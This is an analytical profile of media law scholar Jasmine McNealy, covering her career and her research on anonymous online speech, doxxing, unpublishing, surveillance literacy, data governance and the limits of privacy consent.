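# Jasmine McNealy: Career and Research of a Media Law Scholar at the University of Florida

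## Education and faculty posts

Jasmine E. McNealy is a lawyer and social scientist who studies privacy, surveillance (the systematic collection of information about people by governments or companies) and data governance (the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, use, share and delete data). She is a professor in the Department of Media Production, Management, and Technology at the University of Florida's College of Journalism and Communications, where she also directs a research group called the Infrastructure for Communities, Ecology for Data Hub, or ICED Hub. Her college directory entry, *Jasmine McNealy*, lists both titles and includes publications from 2025. Several older biographies that are still online give lower ranks.

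Her training is in media law, which governs publishing, broadcasting and online speech, including defamation (false statements that damage someone's reputation), privacy and free expression. In the United States, the field begins with the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. The text names only Congress, but courts also apply it to states, cities and public agencies, though not to private companies. A newspaper can therefore delete a reader's comment without violating the First Amendment, but a city that orders the deletion has probably violated it. Lawsuits between private parties still raise First Amendment questions, because a judge who awards damages for an article is using the power of the state against a publisher. The amendment therefore limits the law of defamation, privacy and copyright, as McNealy pointed out in *A Textual Analysis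 of the Influence of McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (2012), an article on anonymous online commenters.

Political speech gets the strongest protection. A law that restricts it must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling state interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Few laws meet this standard. Advertising gets less protection, and a state may punish fraud and defamation within limits the Supreme Court has set. People tend to argue about how much protection new kinds of messages deserve, as they did with junk e-mail, McNealy's first research subject.

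### Degrees from Wisconsin and Florida

McNealy earned a Bachelor of Science in journalism and Afro-American studies at the University of Wisconsin. Her three later degrees are from the University of Florida: a master's, a doctorate in mass communication with an emphasis in media law, and a law degree (juris doctor, or J.D.). The university's notice of her appointment, *Jasmine McNealy Joins Telecommunication Faculty* (2015), dates the master's to 2006 and the doctorate to 2008. Neither the notice nor her directory entry gives a year for the law degree, but she had it by August 2010, when Syracuse University listed it among her qualifications. The biographies also don't give the subject of her dissertation.

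Her master's thesis, *Spam and the First Amendment*, is in the University of Florida's *RI Master's Theses, 1999 – Current*. It surveyed remedies for unsolicited commercial e-mail under state statutes and judge-made law. Unwanted advertisements are still speech, so a state must justify penalising people for sending them. States can more easily penalise deceptive e-mail because the First Amendment gives fraud little protection.

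In 2008, the year she received her doctorate, McNealy published an article on legislative responses to phishing, in which a sender poses as someone trustworthy to extract passwords or money. She returned to her thesis topic in 2017 with "Spam and the First Amendment Redux". In 2022, she applied the idea of phishing to online platforms in "Platforms as Phish Farms".

Law students learn to read statutes and judicial opinions and to argue about what a rule means or ought to be. Doctoral students in mass communication learn to gather evidence about how people and media organisations behave, through surveys, interviews, experiments or systematic coding of texts. A scholar with both degrees can check whether the assumptions behind a legal rule hold for the people it governs, and can then say how the rule should change.

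McNealy used both methods on a small scale in the 2012 article. She collected cases in which someone had used a subpoena to try to identify an anonymous commenter, then sorted the judges' reasoning into themes, as a communication researcher would sort interview transcripts. She has published in both law journals and social-science journals, such as *Computers in Human Behavior* and *New Media & Society*. Students edit most American law reviews, while social-science journals usually send manuscripts to other researchers for review.

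### Louisiana, Syracuse and Kentucky

Before moving fully into academia, McNealy worked as a copy and design editor at *The Gainesville Guardian*, a newspaper in the university's home town. She also taught at Florida as a lecturer. She then moved to Louisiana State University, where she was mainly an assistant professor at the Manship School of Mass Communication and also an adjunct at the Paul M. Hebert Law Center. *Newhouse School announces five new faculty appointments* (Loughlin, 2010) lists these posts in this order but gives no dates. She held the Louisiana post for at least part of the time between her doctorate in 2008 and the summer of 2010. The Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication, the main American body for teachers in the field, also named her one of its scholars for 2009–10.

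Syracuse University's S.I. Newhouse School of Public Communications hired McNealy as an assistant professor starting in the 2010–11 academic year. Her first article under that affiliation was *Plaintiff's Status as a Consideration in Misrepresentation and Promissory Estoppel Cases Against the Media* (2010). It is traditional media law research, based on court decisions, about people who sue journalists for lying to them or breaking a promise.

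Such a plaintiff can bring two main claims. For fraudulent misrepresentation, the plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement, intending the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Promissory estoppel allows recovery for a broken promise even without a binding contract, if the promise was meant to induce reliance and the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. The Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment does not exempt journalists from promissory estoppel claims, because promissory estoppel is a general law that applies to everyone.

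Both claims depend on what counts as reasonable reliance, and McNealy found that courts disagreed. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), a television programme promised the owner of a chain of eye clinics that it would not use undercover surveillance, then sent in fake patients with hidden cameras. Judge Richard Posner ruled against the owner, writing that sources can protect themselves with "a minimum of skepticism about journalistic goals and methods". McNealy argued that this kind of reasoning, applied broadly, could mean that no source should ever rely on a journalist's word.

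Other courts looked at how definite the promise was. A writer for *Glamour* had agreed not to make a woman identifiable in an article about therapists who sexually abused patients. The article gave her a false surname but described her as a lawyer who had served on a particular state task force, and she was the only female lawyer on it. A federal appeals court found the promise definite enough to support a claim. In a later case, NBC had promised to portray a trucking company favourably and to leave out a group critical of the industry. The court found the first promise too vague to support a claim but accepted that the second could.

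McNealy proposed that courts in misrepresentation and estoppel cases also consider who had relied on the promise, including the plaintiff's relationship with the journalist and how much the plaintiff knew about the way the media work. Defamation law already makes a similar distinction by requiring public officials and celebrities to prove more than private citizens do.

McNealy opens with the example of Sara Anderson, a Mayo Clinic patient who had signed a form allowing the clinic to release her name and medical information to the media. Anderson said her doctor had told her that a video interview would be for educating patients, but a television station in her home town then broadcast it. A Minnesota appeals court rejected her claim against the clinic, partly because the form contradicted what she said she had heard. McNealy thought the court had ignored how far patients depend on their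 doctors, and that it could have found Anderson's reliance reasonable if it had considered this.

The proposal would help people with little experience of reporters, but it would also make a newsroom's legal risk depend on how sophisticated each source was, which an editor can't easily know in advance. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since the article quotes fraud decisions in which courts weighed the parties' relationship, intelligence and experience. McNealy was asking courts to formalize what some of them already did. The Anderson case also raises the question of how much a signature on a form proves, which became important in her later work on consent.

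McNealy was still at Syracuse in September 2012, when the article on anonymous commenters appeared. She also published a 2011 review of state wiretap laws as they apply to the press and a 2012 article on the conflict between newsworthiness and the right to be forgotten, the idea that people should be able to have old information about themselves removed. She next joined the School of Library and Information Science at the University of Kentucky. The 2015 Florida notice lists that post without her rank or starting date, so she moved sometime between late 2012 and the summer of 2015.

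Some of McNealy's research already suited a school of library and information science, though it is a less obvious place for a media lawyer than a journalism school. In 2010 she had written about the privacy problems that arise when institutions archive social media posts. A 2013 article dealt with companies that claim information from social media accounts as a trade secret.

### Florida since 2015

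McNealy returned to the University of Florida in autumn 2015 as an assistant professor in what was then the Department of Telecommunication. She first taught undergraduates and graduate students telecommunication law and regulation, the branch of media law that covers broadcasters and communications networks. The Federal Communications Commission makes much of this law in the United States, and McNealy later co-wrote an article on the agency's rules about on-air nudity.

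When she was appointed, she also hosted *New Books in Technology*, a podcast on which authors discuss their new books. That August she had presented a conference paper in San Francisco on deceptive "privacy-promising technologies". Its title proposed a standard of "differential reasonableness", so the central concept of the 2010 article was now part of her work on consumer privacy.

The university's biographies do not date her two promotions. The first came before August 3, 2021, when the University of Florida's *Jasmine McNealy Authors Article on Dark Patterns* (2021) listed her as an associate professor. It probably came some time earlier, because an undated biography from the Boston public broadcaster, WGBH's *Jasmine McNealy, PhD*, lists her as an associate professor in the Department of Telecommunication, and the department had taken its present name by August 2021.

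McNealy seems to have been promoted to full professor around 2024. The directory entry lists her as a scholar that year at the Institute in Critical Quantitative, Computational, and Mixed Methodologies, whose profile of her, *Jasmine McNealy, PhD, JD*, still lists her as an associate professor. The directory entry, which includes publications from 2025, lists her as a professor, as does the University of Florida's AI faculty page, *Jasmine McNealy, Ph.D*.

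Some pages are well out of date. The University of Florida's profile for journalists in its directory of experts, also titled *Jasmine McNealy*, lists her as an associate professor in the Department of Telecommunication. *Jasmine E. McNealy*, from Data & Society, a research institute where she held a fellowship, lists her as an assistant professor and includes work up to May 2021. Where the pages conflict, the college's directory entry is the better guide because it is the most recent and comes from her employer.

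While an associate professor, McNealy was also associate director of the college's Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project. The WGBH biography calls that appointment recent but gives no date. The latest dated record of it is the August 3, 2021, university notice that also gives her rank. The current directory entry lists her ICED Hub directorship but not the Brechner role, which suggests that she has since given it up, though the college may have left it out.

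| Date | Post | Institution | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Louisiana post | Lecturer | University of Florida | Loughlin, August 2010 |
| Until summer 2010; start not dated | Assistant professor, Manship School; adjunct, Hebert Law Center | Louisiana State University | Loughlin, August 2010 |
| Autumn 2010 to at least September 2012 | Assistant professor, Newhouse School | Syracuse University | Loughlin, August 2010; McNealy, September 2012 |
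| Until summer 2015; start not dated | Faculty member (rank not given), School of Library and Information Science | University of Kentucky | University of Florida, September 2015 |
| From autumn 2015 | Assistant professor, Telecommunication | University of Florida | University of Florida, September 2015 |
| By August 2021 | Associate professor; associate director, Brechner First Amendment Project | University of Florida | University of Florida, August 2021 |
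| From about 2024 | Professor, Media Production, Management, and Technology | University of Florida | ICQCM, 2024 scholar's profile; University of Florida directory, with publications to 2025 |

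## Research on anonymous speech online

While at Syracuse, McNealy studied how American judges decide whether to unmask anonymous online commenters. Someone who wants to sue a commenter for defamation usually has to learn the commenter's name first by sending a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) to the website or internet provider. McNealy's 2012 article in the *First Amendment Law Review* examined how judges in these disputes used *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision about leaflets.

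### The leaflets in Ohio

In 1988 the public schools in Westerville, Ohio, had a $4 million budget gap and wanted voters to approve a tax. While officials met at a middle school to discuss the tax, Margaret McIntyre, her son and a friend put leaflets opposing it on windshields in the parking lot. Some leaflets had her name on them, but others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required political literature to include the name and address of whoever issued it, according to the Federal Election Commission's summary of the case. A school official warned McIntyre that she was breaking the law, but she came back the next evening with more leaflets.

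Voters rejected the tax twice before approving it that autumn. The same official then filed a complaint, and the Ohio Elections Commission fined McIntyre $100. Ohio's highest court upheld the fine. McIntyre had died by the time the case reached the US Supreme Court, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, but the Court ruled seven to two in her favour.

The majority applied strict scrutiny because the leaflets were political speech. Ohio argued that voters benefit from knowing who wrote a leaflet, but the Court treated the author's name as content that the author is free to leave out. The state had a better argument about preventing fraud and libel, but its law also covered honest leaflets, and Ohio already had a separate law against fraudulent political speech. The Court had struck down a California city's ban on anonymous leaflets for much the same reason in *Talley v. California*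 (1960).

The majority also defended anonymity in general, calling it "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". People may hide their names because they fear losing a job, being punished by officials or being shunned by neighbours, or just because they value their privacy. The Federalist Papers, which argued for ratifying the Constitution, appeared under a pen name.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist. He noted that the law did not stop anyone from expressing a political idea, and he thought a name deserves less protection because it conveys no such idea. He would have deferred to the legislature, whose interest in protecting voters he found compelling, and he worried that a right to anonymity would make deceit easier. The two sides disagreed largely about how people behave. The majority thought some people would stay silent if they had to give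 their names, while Scalia doubted that anonymity played a significant part in democratic politics.

### From leaflets to online comments

McNealy asked whether courts were applying *McIntyre* to online comments and, if so, whether they applied it only to political ones. The article opens with a dispute in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina. In August 2009 a commenter calling himself "Elmer Fudd" asked on the website of *The Sun News* why nobody had covered a sheriff's raid on the local Chamber of Commerce. A sheriff's spokesman said there had been no raid, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Myrtle Beach Area Chamber of Commerce v. "Elmer Fudd"* (2009). The Chamber sued the commenter for defamation and subpoenaed the newspaper for his identity.

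*The Sun News* was not a party to the lawsuit. It forwarded the subpoena to the commenter and gave him until October 2 to respond, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Dear Elmer Fudd* reported at the time. Two days before the deadline, he asked the court to protect his right to speak anonymously. He also said he had not had enough time to find a lawyer, and no lawyer appeared for him at the December hearing. The court ordered the newspaper to hand over what it had, which was an e-mail address but no name. The founder of another local chamber of commerce, also under subpoena, then said that the commenter was a former mayor. The Digital Media Law Project cites no other evidence for this.

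Unlike Ohio, which had punished unsigned leaflets whether or not they were true, the Chamber was suing over particular statements that it said were false. Caroline Strickland argued in a 2001 law review article that courts should therefore not rely on *McIntyre* in online defamation cases. She wrote that the Supreme Court had been reviewing a restriction on political speech, whereas most online defamation suits concerned comments about companies, and that libel gets little constitutional protection. McNealy replied that when a plaintiff asks for a commenter's name, no court has yet decided whether the comment is defamatory. A judge who assumes that it is may expose an innocent commenter, who cannot become anonymous again by winning the case later.

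McNealy searched two legal databases, LexisNexis and Westlaw, for works citing *McIntyre*. She found 1,853, of which 432 were court opinions. Adding the words "Internet" and "online" reduced these to 38 cases. She also searched a database of legal threats against online speakers and excluded cases about conduct rather than speech. The final total was still 38, and the article does not explain how the extra search and the exclusions affected it. The cases dated from January 1996 to April 2011. For each one, she noted the kind of website, the legal claim and the outcome, then read every passage that cited *McIntyre* to see how the judge used it.

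Nearly all the judges cited *McIntyre* for the basic rule that the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. Some cited it for the reasons people have for hiding their names, and others for the long American history of anonymous political writing. Few applied the strict scrutiny that had decided the original case. Thirty-two of the 38 cases involved claims of false speech, so judges were citing *McIntyre* outside the political setting it came from. Several added that the protection had limits. A federal court in Louisiana, for example, found no right to anonymity for libelous or misleading statements.

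McNealy concluded that *McIntyre* had been less influential than scholars expected. Judges tended to cite it at the start of an opinion and then decide the case on other grounds. In a 2011 decision, for instance, a federal appeals court cited it for the value and history of anonymous speech but not when discussing the limits on free speech. The court then left in place an order to identify several commenters.

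This conclusion may understate the decision's influence. Courts ordered disclosure in only a few of the 38 cases. Most of the rulings that protected a commenter used one of two tests, both from decisions that cite *McIntyre* for the right to speak anonymously. McNealy collected only cases that cited *McIntyre* and called them a fraction of all disputes over anonymous online speech, but gave no figure for the total. The study therefore can't show how often judges ignored the decision.

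### Weighing anonymity against defamation

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, so people defamed by an anonymous commenter often have no one else to sue. If the website can also keep the commenter's name secret, the injured person has no remedy. But a company can also file a weak defamation suit just to find out who its critics are. Even commenters who have said nothing false may be unable to afford a defence, and others who see what happened to them may decide not to post.

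Courts in McNealy's study most often used the test from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001). A company had sued people who criticised its president and its accounting on a Yahoo forum, and a New Jersey appeals court set out what a plaintiff must do to learn a commenter's name. The commenter must get notice and a chance to object. The plaintiff must identify the exact statements and produce enough evidence to support a defamation claim. The judge then weighs the strength of that evidence and the plaintiff's need for the name against the commenter's right to anonymity.

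"Elmer Fudd" would have had difficulty staying anonymous under this test. *The Sun News* had given him notice, and the Chamber could point to exact posts. Whether deputies had raided the Chamber's offices was a question of fact, and the sheriff's department had answered it. The Chamber would still have needed evidence for the rest of its claim, and the judge could have decided that his anonymity mattered more. A commenter who had only called the Chamber useless would have been much safer, since nobody can prove an opinion false.

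Delaware's highest court simplified the test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), after an anonymous blog post accused a town councilman of paranoia and mental deterioration. The plaintiff must make reasonable efforts to notify the commenter and have enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge throws out claims too weak for trial. The test has no separate balancing step, though an Arizona court later added one. Delaware courts were still using *Cahill* in January 2022 (Delaware Courts, 2022). An Illinois court rejected the *Dendrite* protections in *Maxon v. Ottawa Publishing* (2010) and ordered a newspaper to identify readers, some of whom had accused the plaintiff of taking bribes.

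*Shielding anonymous commenters*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes an Indiana case in which a reader of *The Indianapolis Star* had suggested that "missing" money from a charity was in the bank accounts of its former president and others. The newspaper argued that state law absolutely protected the reader as a confidential source, but the court disagreed and adopted the *Dendrite* test instead. Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer who filed a brief in the case, thought the judges were troubled that the former president would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The newspaper's lawyer did not think this had influenced them.

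*Dendrite* seems a reasonable compromise because it protects critics from weak lawsuits while letting people with evidence proceed. It is harder on people who have been defamed but can't yet prove it. It applies only when someone asks a court for a name, so a newspaper that already knows who a commenter is can still publish the name.

### How readers reacted in Cleveland

Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* unmasked an anonymous commenter in March 2010. The commenter, "lawmiss", had written on the newspaper's companion website, cleveland.com, about the mental state of a reporter's relative. An online editor looked up the e-mail address behind the account and found that it belonged to Shirley Strickland Saffold, a local judge. "Lawmiss" had also commented on three of Saffold's cases, two of them death-penalty cases. Saffold denied writing the comments. Her daughter said she herself had written "quite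 a few, more than five" of the more than 80 comments, according to the newspaper's own report, *Cleveland newspaper causes stir by unmasking anonymous poster* (Gomez, 2010).

The editor, Susan Goldberg, conceded that perhaps the newspaper should not have looked, but argued that it could not keep quiet once it knew. She said defendants' lives were at stake and readers would have lost trust in a newspaper that hid the connection. Bob Steele, a journalism ethicist, agreed that the story deserved publication but objected to using registration records for reporting, because nobody had been in immediate danger and there was no clear suspicion of judicial misconduct when the search began. The website's owner said it would block journalists from seeing users' e-mail addresses, according to the First Amendment Coalition's copy of the report. Saffold and her daughter sued, then dropped the case in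 December 2010 after a financial settlement with the website company, according to Dissent (2010), in *Saffolds dismiss lawsuit against Plain Dealer, settle with Advance Internet*.

The newspaper also took a legal risk. *Cleveland Newspaper Unmasks Anonymous Commenter*, a blog post by the law firm Brooks Pierce, predicted that the next person to subpoena the *Plain Dealer* for a commenter's name would use the story against it. A newspaper that unmasks commenters when it suits its own reporting will find it harder to convince a judge that their anonymity is important.

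"Readers React Negatively to Disclosure of Poster's Identity", which McNealy published in the *Newspaper Research Journal* in 2017, is a qualitative case study of how people posting on cleveland.com reacted to the disclosure. They considered privacy a significant issue and thought the newspaper had violated its ethical duties, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Jasmine McNealy Comments on Revealing Anonymous Sources and Identity Theft Protection*. McNealy concluded that outing a commenter can have negative consequences for a news organisation.

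The article calls what the newspaper did "doxxing", which means publishing the identity or personal details of someone who had been anonymous. In a 2018 essay for *The Conversation*, McNealy explained that much of the personal information online is harmless until someone pieces it together and publishes it, and that hackers are not the only ones who do this, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Jasmine McNealy Authors Article on the Perils of Internet Doxxing* (2018). In *The Construction of Doxxing in Judicial Opinions*, a study of 82 opinions and 14 state laws, Lurie defines the word more narrowly, as publication intended to make other people harass someone. The *Plain Dealer*'s story probably would not meet that definition, since Goldberg's stated purpose was to inform the public about a judge.

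A study of one newspaper can identify readers' objections but not how common they are. The people who posted probably cared more than most about anonymity, since many used nicknames on the same site and the newspaper could have looked them up too. The case was also unusual because few commenters have any connection to a judge in a capital trial. *Media Doxing*, a 2025 student law review article, cites McNealy's study as finding that readers "overwhelmingly" considered the disclosure unethical. That may be true of those who posted, but their comments are weak evidence of what the newspaper's readers as a whole thought.

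*Users Support Online Anonymity Despite Increasing Negativity* (Rosenberry, 2011) lends the finding some support. It found that participants in newspaper forums blamed anonymity for rude comments but mostly wanted to keep it. Still, readers' disapproval doesn't settle whether Goldberg was right. The defendants in Saffold's court had the most at stake, and they had good reason to want to know who was commenting on their cases.

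### When to remove a published story

Editors face a similar problem when someone asks them to take down an accurate story. Old articles used to be hard to find, but now they can appear whenever an employer searches for a name. McNealy and L. B. Alexander proposed a way to handle these requests in "A Framework for Unpublishing Decisions", which *Digital Journalism* published online in 2017 and in print in 2018. They saw a conflict between journalists' duties to report the truth and to avoid causing harm. Milosavljević, Poler and Čeferin (2020) explain in *In the Name of the Right to be Forgotten* that the framework weighs the sensitivity of the information against its news value.

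Some requests are easy to judge this way. According to the ABA Journal's *Erasing the News*, a woman asked the *Tampa Bay Times* in 2016 to delete a years-old story for which she had talked to a reporter at 19, while interviewing for a job with a "naked maids" cleaning service. The information was embarrassing and had little news value left, so the framework would favour removing it. A report of a criminal trial is harder to judge. An acquitted defendant may be unable to find work, but the public has a lasting interest in knowing whom the state prosecutes. Adding the acquittal to the story might be fairer than deleting it.

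The two criteria have no common scale, so editors can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about what to do. But the criteria do give editors a shared set of questions, which many newsrooms lack. Milosavljević and colleagues interviewed editors at five Slovenian news sites and found that the sites had no written guidelines and made inconsistent decisions.

Many editors object to removal because it alters the public record. Journalists often think of their work as the "first draft of history", and some told the researcher Deborah Dwyer that unpublishing was anathema, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Lack of industry guidance on 'unpublishing' practices* (2022). Someone searching an archive usually can't tell that a story is missing, and a story that seems trivial today may matter if its subject later runs for office. Removal may also favour the powerful, since the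 Slovenian editors said that prominent people often sent requests through law firms.

Dwyer came to support committees that decide such requests. In Nieman Lab's *Unprepared for unpublishing* (2019), she said that the cases so far had come from individuals and that requests from companies or governments would be different. The Cleveland newsroom also became more willing to protect people's names. Its editor, Chris Quinn, announced a "right-to-be-forgotten" effort in summer 2018, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

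Editors can often reduce the harm without deleting a story, by hiding it from search engines or removing only the person's name. In 2016, Belgium's highest court approved removing the name from a newspaper report about a driver convicted over a fatal crash about twenty years earlier. If an editor does delete a story, the Slovenian journalists' ethics body recommends telling the public why, so that readers at least know it was removed.

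## Fellowships and research on surveillance and consent

From 2018, McNealy increasingly studied the collection of records that identify people, such as the website records needed to unmask an anonymous commenter, and how people with little power protect themselves from that collection. She held three fellowships in 2018–19: at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society; at Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation; and at Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab, where she was a non-resident fellow. Stanford dates its fellowship to 2018–19, though Data & Society still described her as a Stanford fellow in January 2020.

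Harvard's Berkman Klein Center listed McNealy as a faculty associate by December 2019 and again in 2022 and 2023. Its July 2026 profile describes her Florida post but not her role at Harvard, though her University of Florida directory entry still listed her as a Berkman Klein faculty associate in August 2026. In 2026, Data & Society listed her as an attorney and tenured professor at the University of Florida, above a biography that still called her an assistant professor.

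### Surveillance literacy

McNealy's fellowship project was about surveillance literacy, or what people know about who is watching them and how to limit that surveillance. She planned to study how anti-surveillance education arose in marginalised groups and which cultural, behavioural and political factors shaped it, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Jasmine McNealy Named Data & Society Research Institute Fellow* (2018).

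In *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Jasmine McNealy*, an interview from the summer before the fellowship, McNealy told Gipson and Mair that she had noticed a change among privacy campaigners. Community groups led by people of colour, including CryptoHarlem in New York, Lucy Parsons Labs in Chicago and Oakland Privacy in California, had appeared alongside national organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. These community groups worked on local laws about police technology and held "cryptoparties", where people learn the basics of protecting their privacy. McNealy thought mainstream campaigners too often blamed people for using computers badly, forgetting that some were on their first computer or had only a phone. She also described older defences among Black Americans, such as handing down warnings about people listening in on phone calls.

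In the same interview, McNealy said she no longer believed that an average person existed. Judges use an imaginary "reasonable" or "average" person to decide what someone could fairly have expected or should have done. She said academia had taught her to ignore race, gender, sexuality and class. A police camera on a street corner, for example, may hardly bother a resident whom officers have never stopped, but worry a neighbour whom they stop every month. A court that asks what the average resident expects can easily overlook the neighbour's worry.

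In her 2010 article on journalists' broken promises, McNealy had already asked courts to consider who the plaintiff was, but mainly the plaintiff's relationships and knowledge of the media. Her newer view is harder to turn into a legal test, because police and companies need to know in advance what the law allows, and a standard that varies with each person's background makes that difficult.

In *Cryptoparty as Rent Party* (June 2019), McNealy compared cryptoparties to the rent parties of the Harlem Renaissance, where tenants raised rent money with a night of jazz. She described both as "community as technology", meaning that neighbours organise to provide what government and civil society have failed to. McNealy saw a similar kind of freedom in learning to avoid harmful surveillance.

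The comparison also suggests a limit to what cryptoparties can do. Someone who learns to encrypt messages at one still can't do much about the camera on a neighbour's door, just as a rent party helped with this month's rent but didn't lower next month's. McNealy's claim is an interpretation of what these groups do, and she does not seem to have published a study measuring whether the people they teach become harder to track.

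### The ecological approach

In *An Ecological Approach to Data Governance*, published on January 8, 2020, McNealy (2020) argued that the United States governs data badly because people think of it as property. Data & Society was describing her as an associate professor by then. She restated the argument in an invited talk for the American Physical Society in 2021 and published an article with the same title in the *Notre Dame Journal of Law, Ethics & Public Policy* in December 2023. The Knight Foundation also gave her $50,000 to analyse how laws, court decisions and company policies frame the use of data, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Jasmine McNealy Comments on Data Governance and the Perceived Technology Neutrality*.

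McNealy had several objections to treating data as property. Owners can use a thing and keep others away from it, but the state limits those rights and can take land if it pays compensation. She feared that it could take data in the same way. American law has also denied property rights to many people, including Native Americans who lost their land and African Americans whom it treated as property. Under the rule of capture, a landowner who drills into an oil reservoir can pump out all the oil, including the part under the neighbours' land. If this rule applied to data, whoever collected it would own it.

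Sareeta Amrute, Data & Society's director of research, asked why the answer was not simply stronger property rights. McNealy replied that property would limit people's control over representations of themselves and leave the government free to take those representations. Her reply is not entirely convincing, because privacy rights have limits too. A legislature could also avoid the capture problem by giving ownership to the person the data describes.

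Her better argument is that data often describes several people at once. A DNA profile contains information about a whole family, so one relative's right to share it conflicts with another's right to keep it private. Deciding who owns the data can't resolve this conflict. McNealy therefore defined data as "a system of networked representations or observations". Someone has chosen what to record and how to label it, and the record connects to other people and records.

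McNealy divided the system around data into four levels. The microsystem is the data itself, and the mesosystem is the network of people connected to it. The exosystem contains institutions such as police forces and the media. The macrosystem is the political, economic, legal and social environment. She admitted that her diagram of these levels was too tidy, and showed a photograph of a crowded Shanghai street as a better picture of an ecosystem.

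One of her examples was Amazon's Ring doorbell camera, which can film people almost 30 feet out into the street. Under a property model, the video belongs to the homeowner, who also licenses it to Ring permanently. At the time, Ring had partnerships with about 400 law enforcement agencies, which could keep any footage they received forever. Many of the videos homeowners sent to police showed people just walking past. Those people had not agreed to any of this, and some ended up on television or in the company's advertising without having been convicted of a crime.

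McNealy wants regulators to ask who the data represents, why someone is collecting it, which institutions are involved and what effects they have, and what political and social conditions lie behind it. She also wants them to involve the communities most likely to be harmed, and to ask at the point of collection whether anyone should collect the data at all. For Ring, this could lead to limits on how much of the street a camera records or how long police keep the footage. A regulator who thinks of data as property would mainly ask whether the homeowner had agreed to share the video.

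McNealy does not say how to decide when the answers conflict. The same video may help catch a thief and also cast suspicion on a teenager walking home. She accepted that involving communities would be slower but thought the results would be much better. She has not tested this claim against ordinary regulation.

Other scholars have reached similar conclusions. Viljoen (2021) argues that data collection can create or worsen social inequality, and that individual rights should therefore give way to more democratic institutions. In *Data as an economic good, data as a commons, and data governance*, Purtova and van Maanen (2024) also propose an ecological approach, but warn that data governance often distracts from other digital problems. The warning applies to Ring, since better rules for video would not stop homeowners from treating strangers as suspects.

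### Why consent is not enough

McNealy's chapter "Consent (Still) Won't Save Us", in *Feminist Cyberlaw* (2024), is about notice and consent, the model in which a company tells people how it will use their data and they agree or refuse. She traces the model to Alan Westin's 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*, which defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. McNealy argues that nobody can have this much control.

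People who click "agree" soon lose track of their data. Hackers steal it, and companies share it with other companies, then point to the privacy policy when someone complains. Under the third-party doctrine in American law, police generally don't need a warrant to get information that a person has given to a bank or utility company. To stay in control, people would have to foresee all these uses and keep checking on them, which nobody has time to do. *Beyond Consent*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, cites a Pew Research Center figure that only 9% of users read an entire privacy policy before agreeing to it. Avoiding a technology doesn't always protect people either, because some companies and governments use it on them without their knowledge.

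Better notices would not solve this. McNealy borrows the "transparency paradox" from the scholar Helen Nissenbaum: a notice that covers every use of the data is too detailed for most people to understand, but simplifying it removes details they need.

Consent also depends on context. In *Multimedia WMAZ v. Kubach* (1994), a man had told about sixty people, including relatives, friends and members of a support group, that he was HIV-positive. He then appeared on a television programme that promised to hide his identity but failed to. The court found that he could still expect privacy, because he had told people who cared about him. McNealy argues that, similarly, someone who agrees to use a website has not agreed to everything its owner might do with their data.

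Her last step concerns lawsuits. Illinois requires companies to inform people before collecting biometric data such as face scans. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in 2021 to settle a suit under this law, and Google agreed to pay $100 million in 2022. Both suits were about whether the company had obtained consent. McNealy objects that focusing on individual choice does not stop companies from using data in ways people never imagined. She wants the law to prohibit some kinds of collection and sharing from the start, even if this makes certain businesses impossible, but she does not say which kinds.

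Her example of Clearview AI is less persuasive. The company copied photos from social media without asking for consent and sold access to a database of faces, so the example doesn't show that consent fails when a company does ask. The Illinois law also had some effect, since Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its face database to private companies.

The chapter is a legal argument that draws on court cases and other scholars' research. McNealy did not survey users, test different notices, or measure whether bans would leave people better off. Her argument does show that consent should not be the only protection. She still calls individual choice important, so her position is milder than the chapter's title suggests.

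### Genetic data and relatives

Genetic data, which McNealy has discussed elsewhere but not in the chapter, makes her case stronger. People upload DNA profiles to the website GEDmatch to find relatives. In April 2018 news broke that police had used the site to identify a suspect in the case of the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California. McNealy pointed out that the suspect had never used GEDmatch, but a cousin had.

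The cousin could have read all of GEDmatch's terms before agreeing to them and still not have known how police might use the site. GEDmatch rewrote its terms on disclosure to police only after the news broke, when it already had about a million users. Users could later choose whether police could search their profiles, but in November 2019 it emerged that a Florida judge had given an officer access to the whole database. Even perfect terms would have informed only the cousin. Other family members share some of the same DNA, but they received no notice and had no account to delete.

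Hackers used stolen passwords to enter about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe, or 0.1% of the total. From there they reached information about nearly half of all customers through a feature that connects relatives. Those customers had chosen to use the feature, but they had agreed only to be found by relatives.

Asking every relative for permission would not work. Few people could name all their third cousins, and if each had a veto, any one of them could stop everyone else from sharing their own DNA.

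### A defence of individual consent

Biobanks store blood, tissue and related data for medical research, often before anyone knows what the research will be. In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) compare several ways of asking donors for permission. With broad consent, donors agree once to a range of future studies. Tiered consent lets them choose categories, such as cancer research. Meta-consent lets them decide when and how researchers should ask them, and dynamic consent lets them update their choices online over time. But donors who get too many requests may stop thinking about them.

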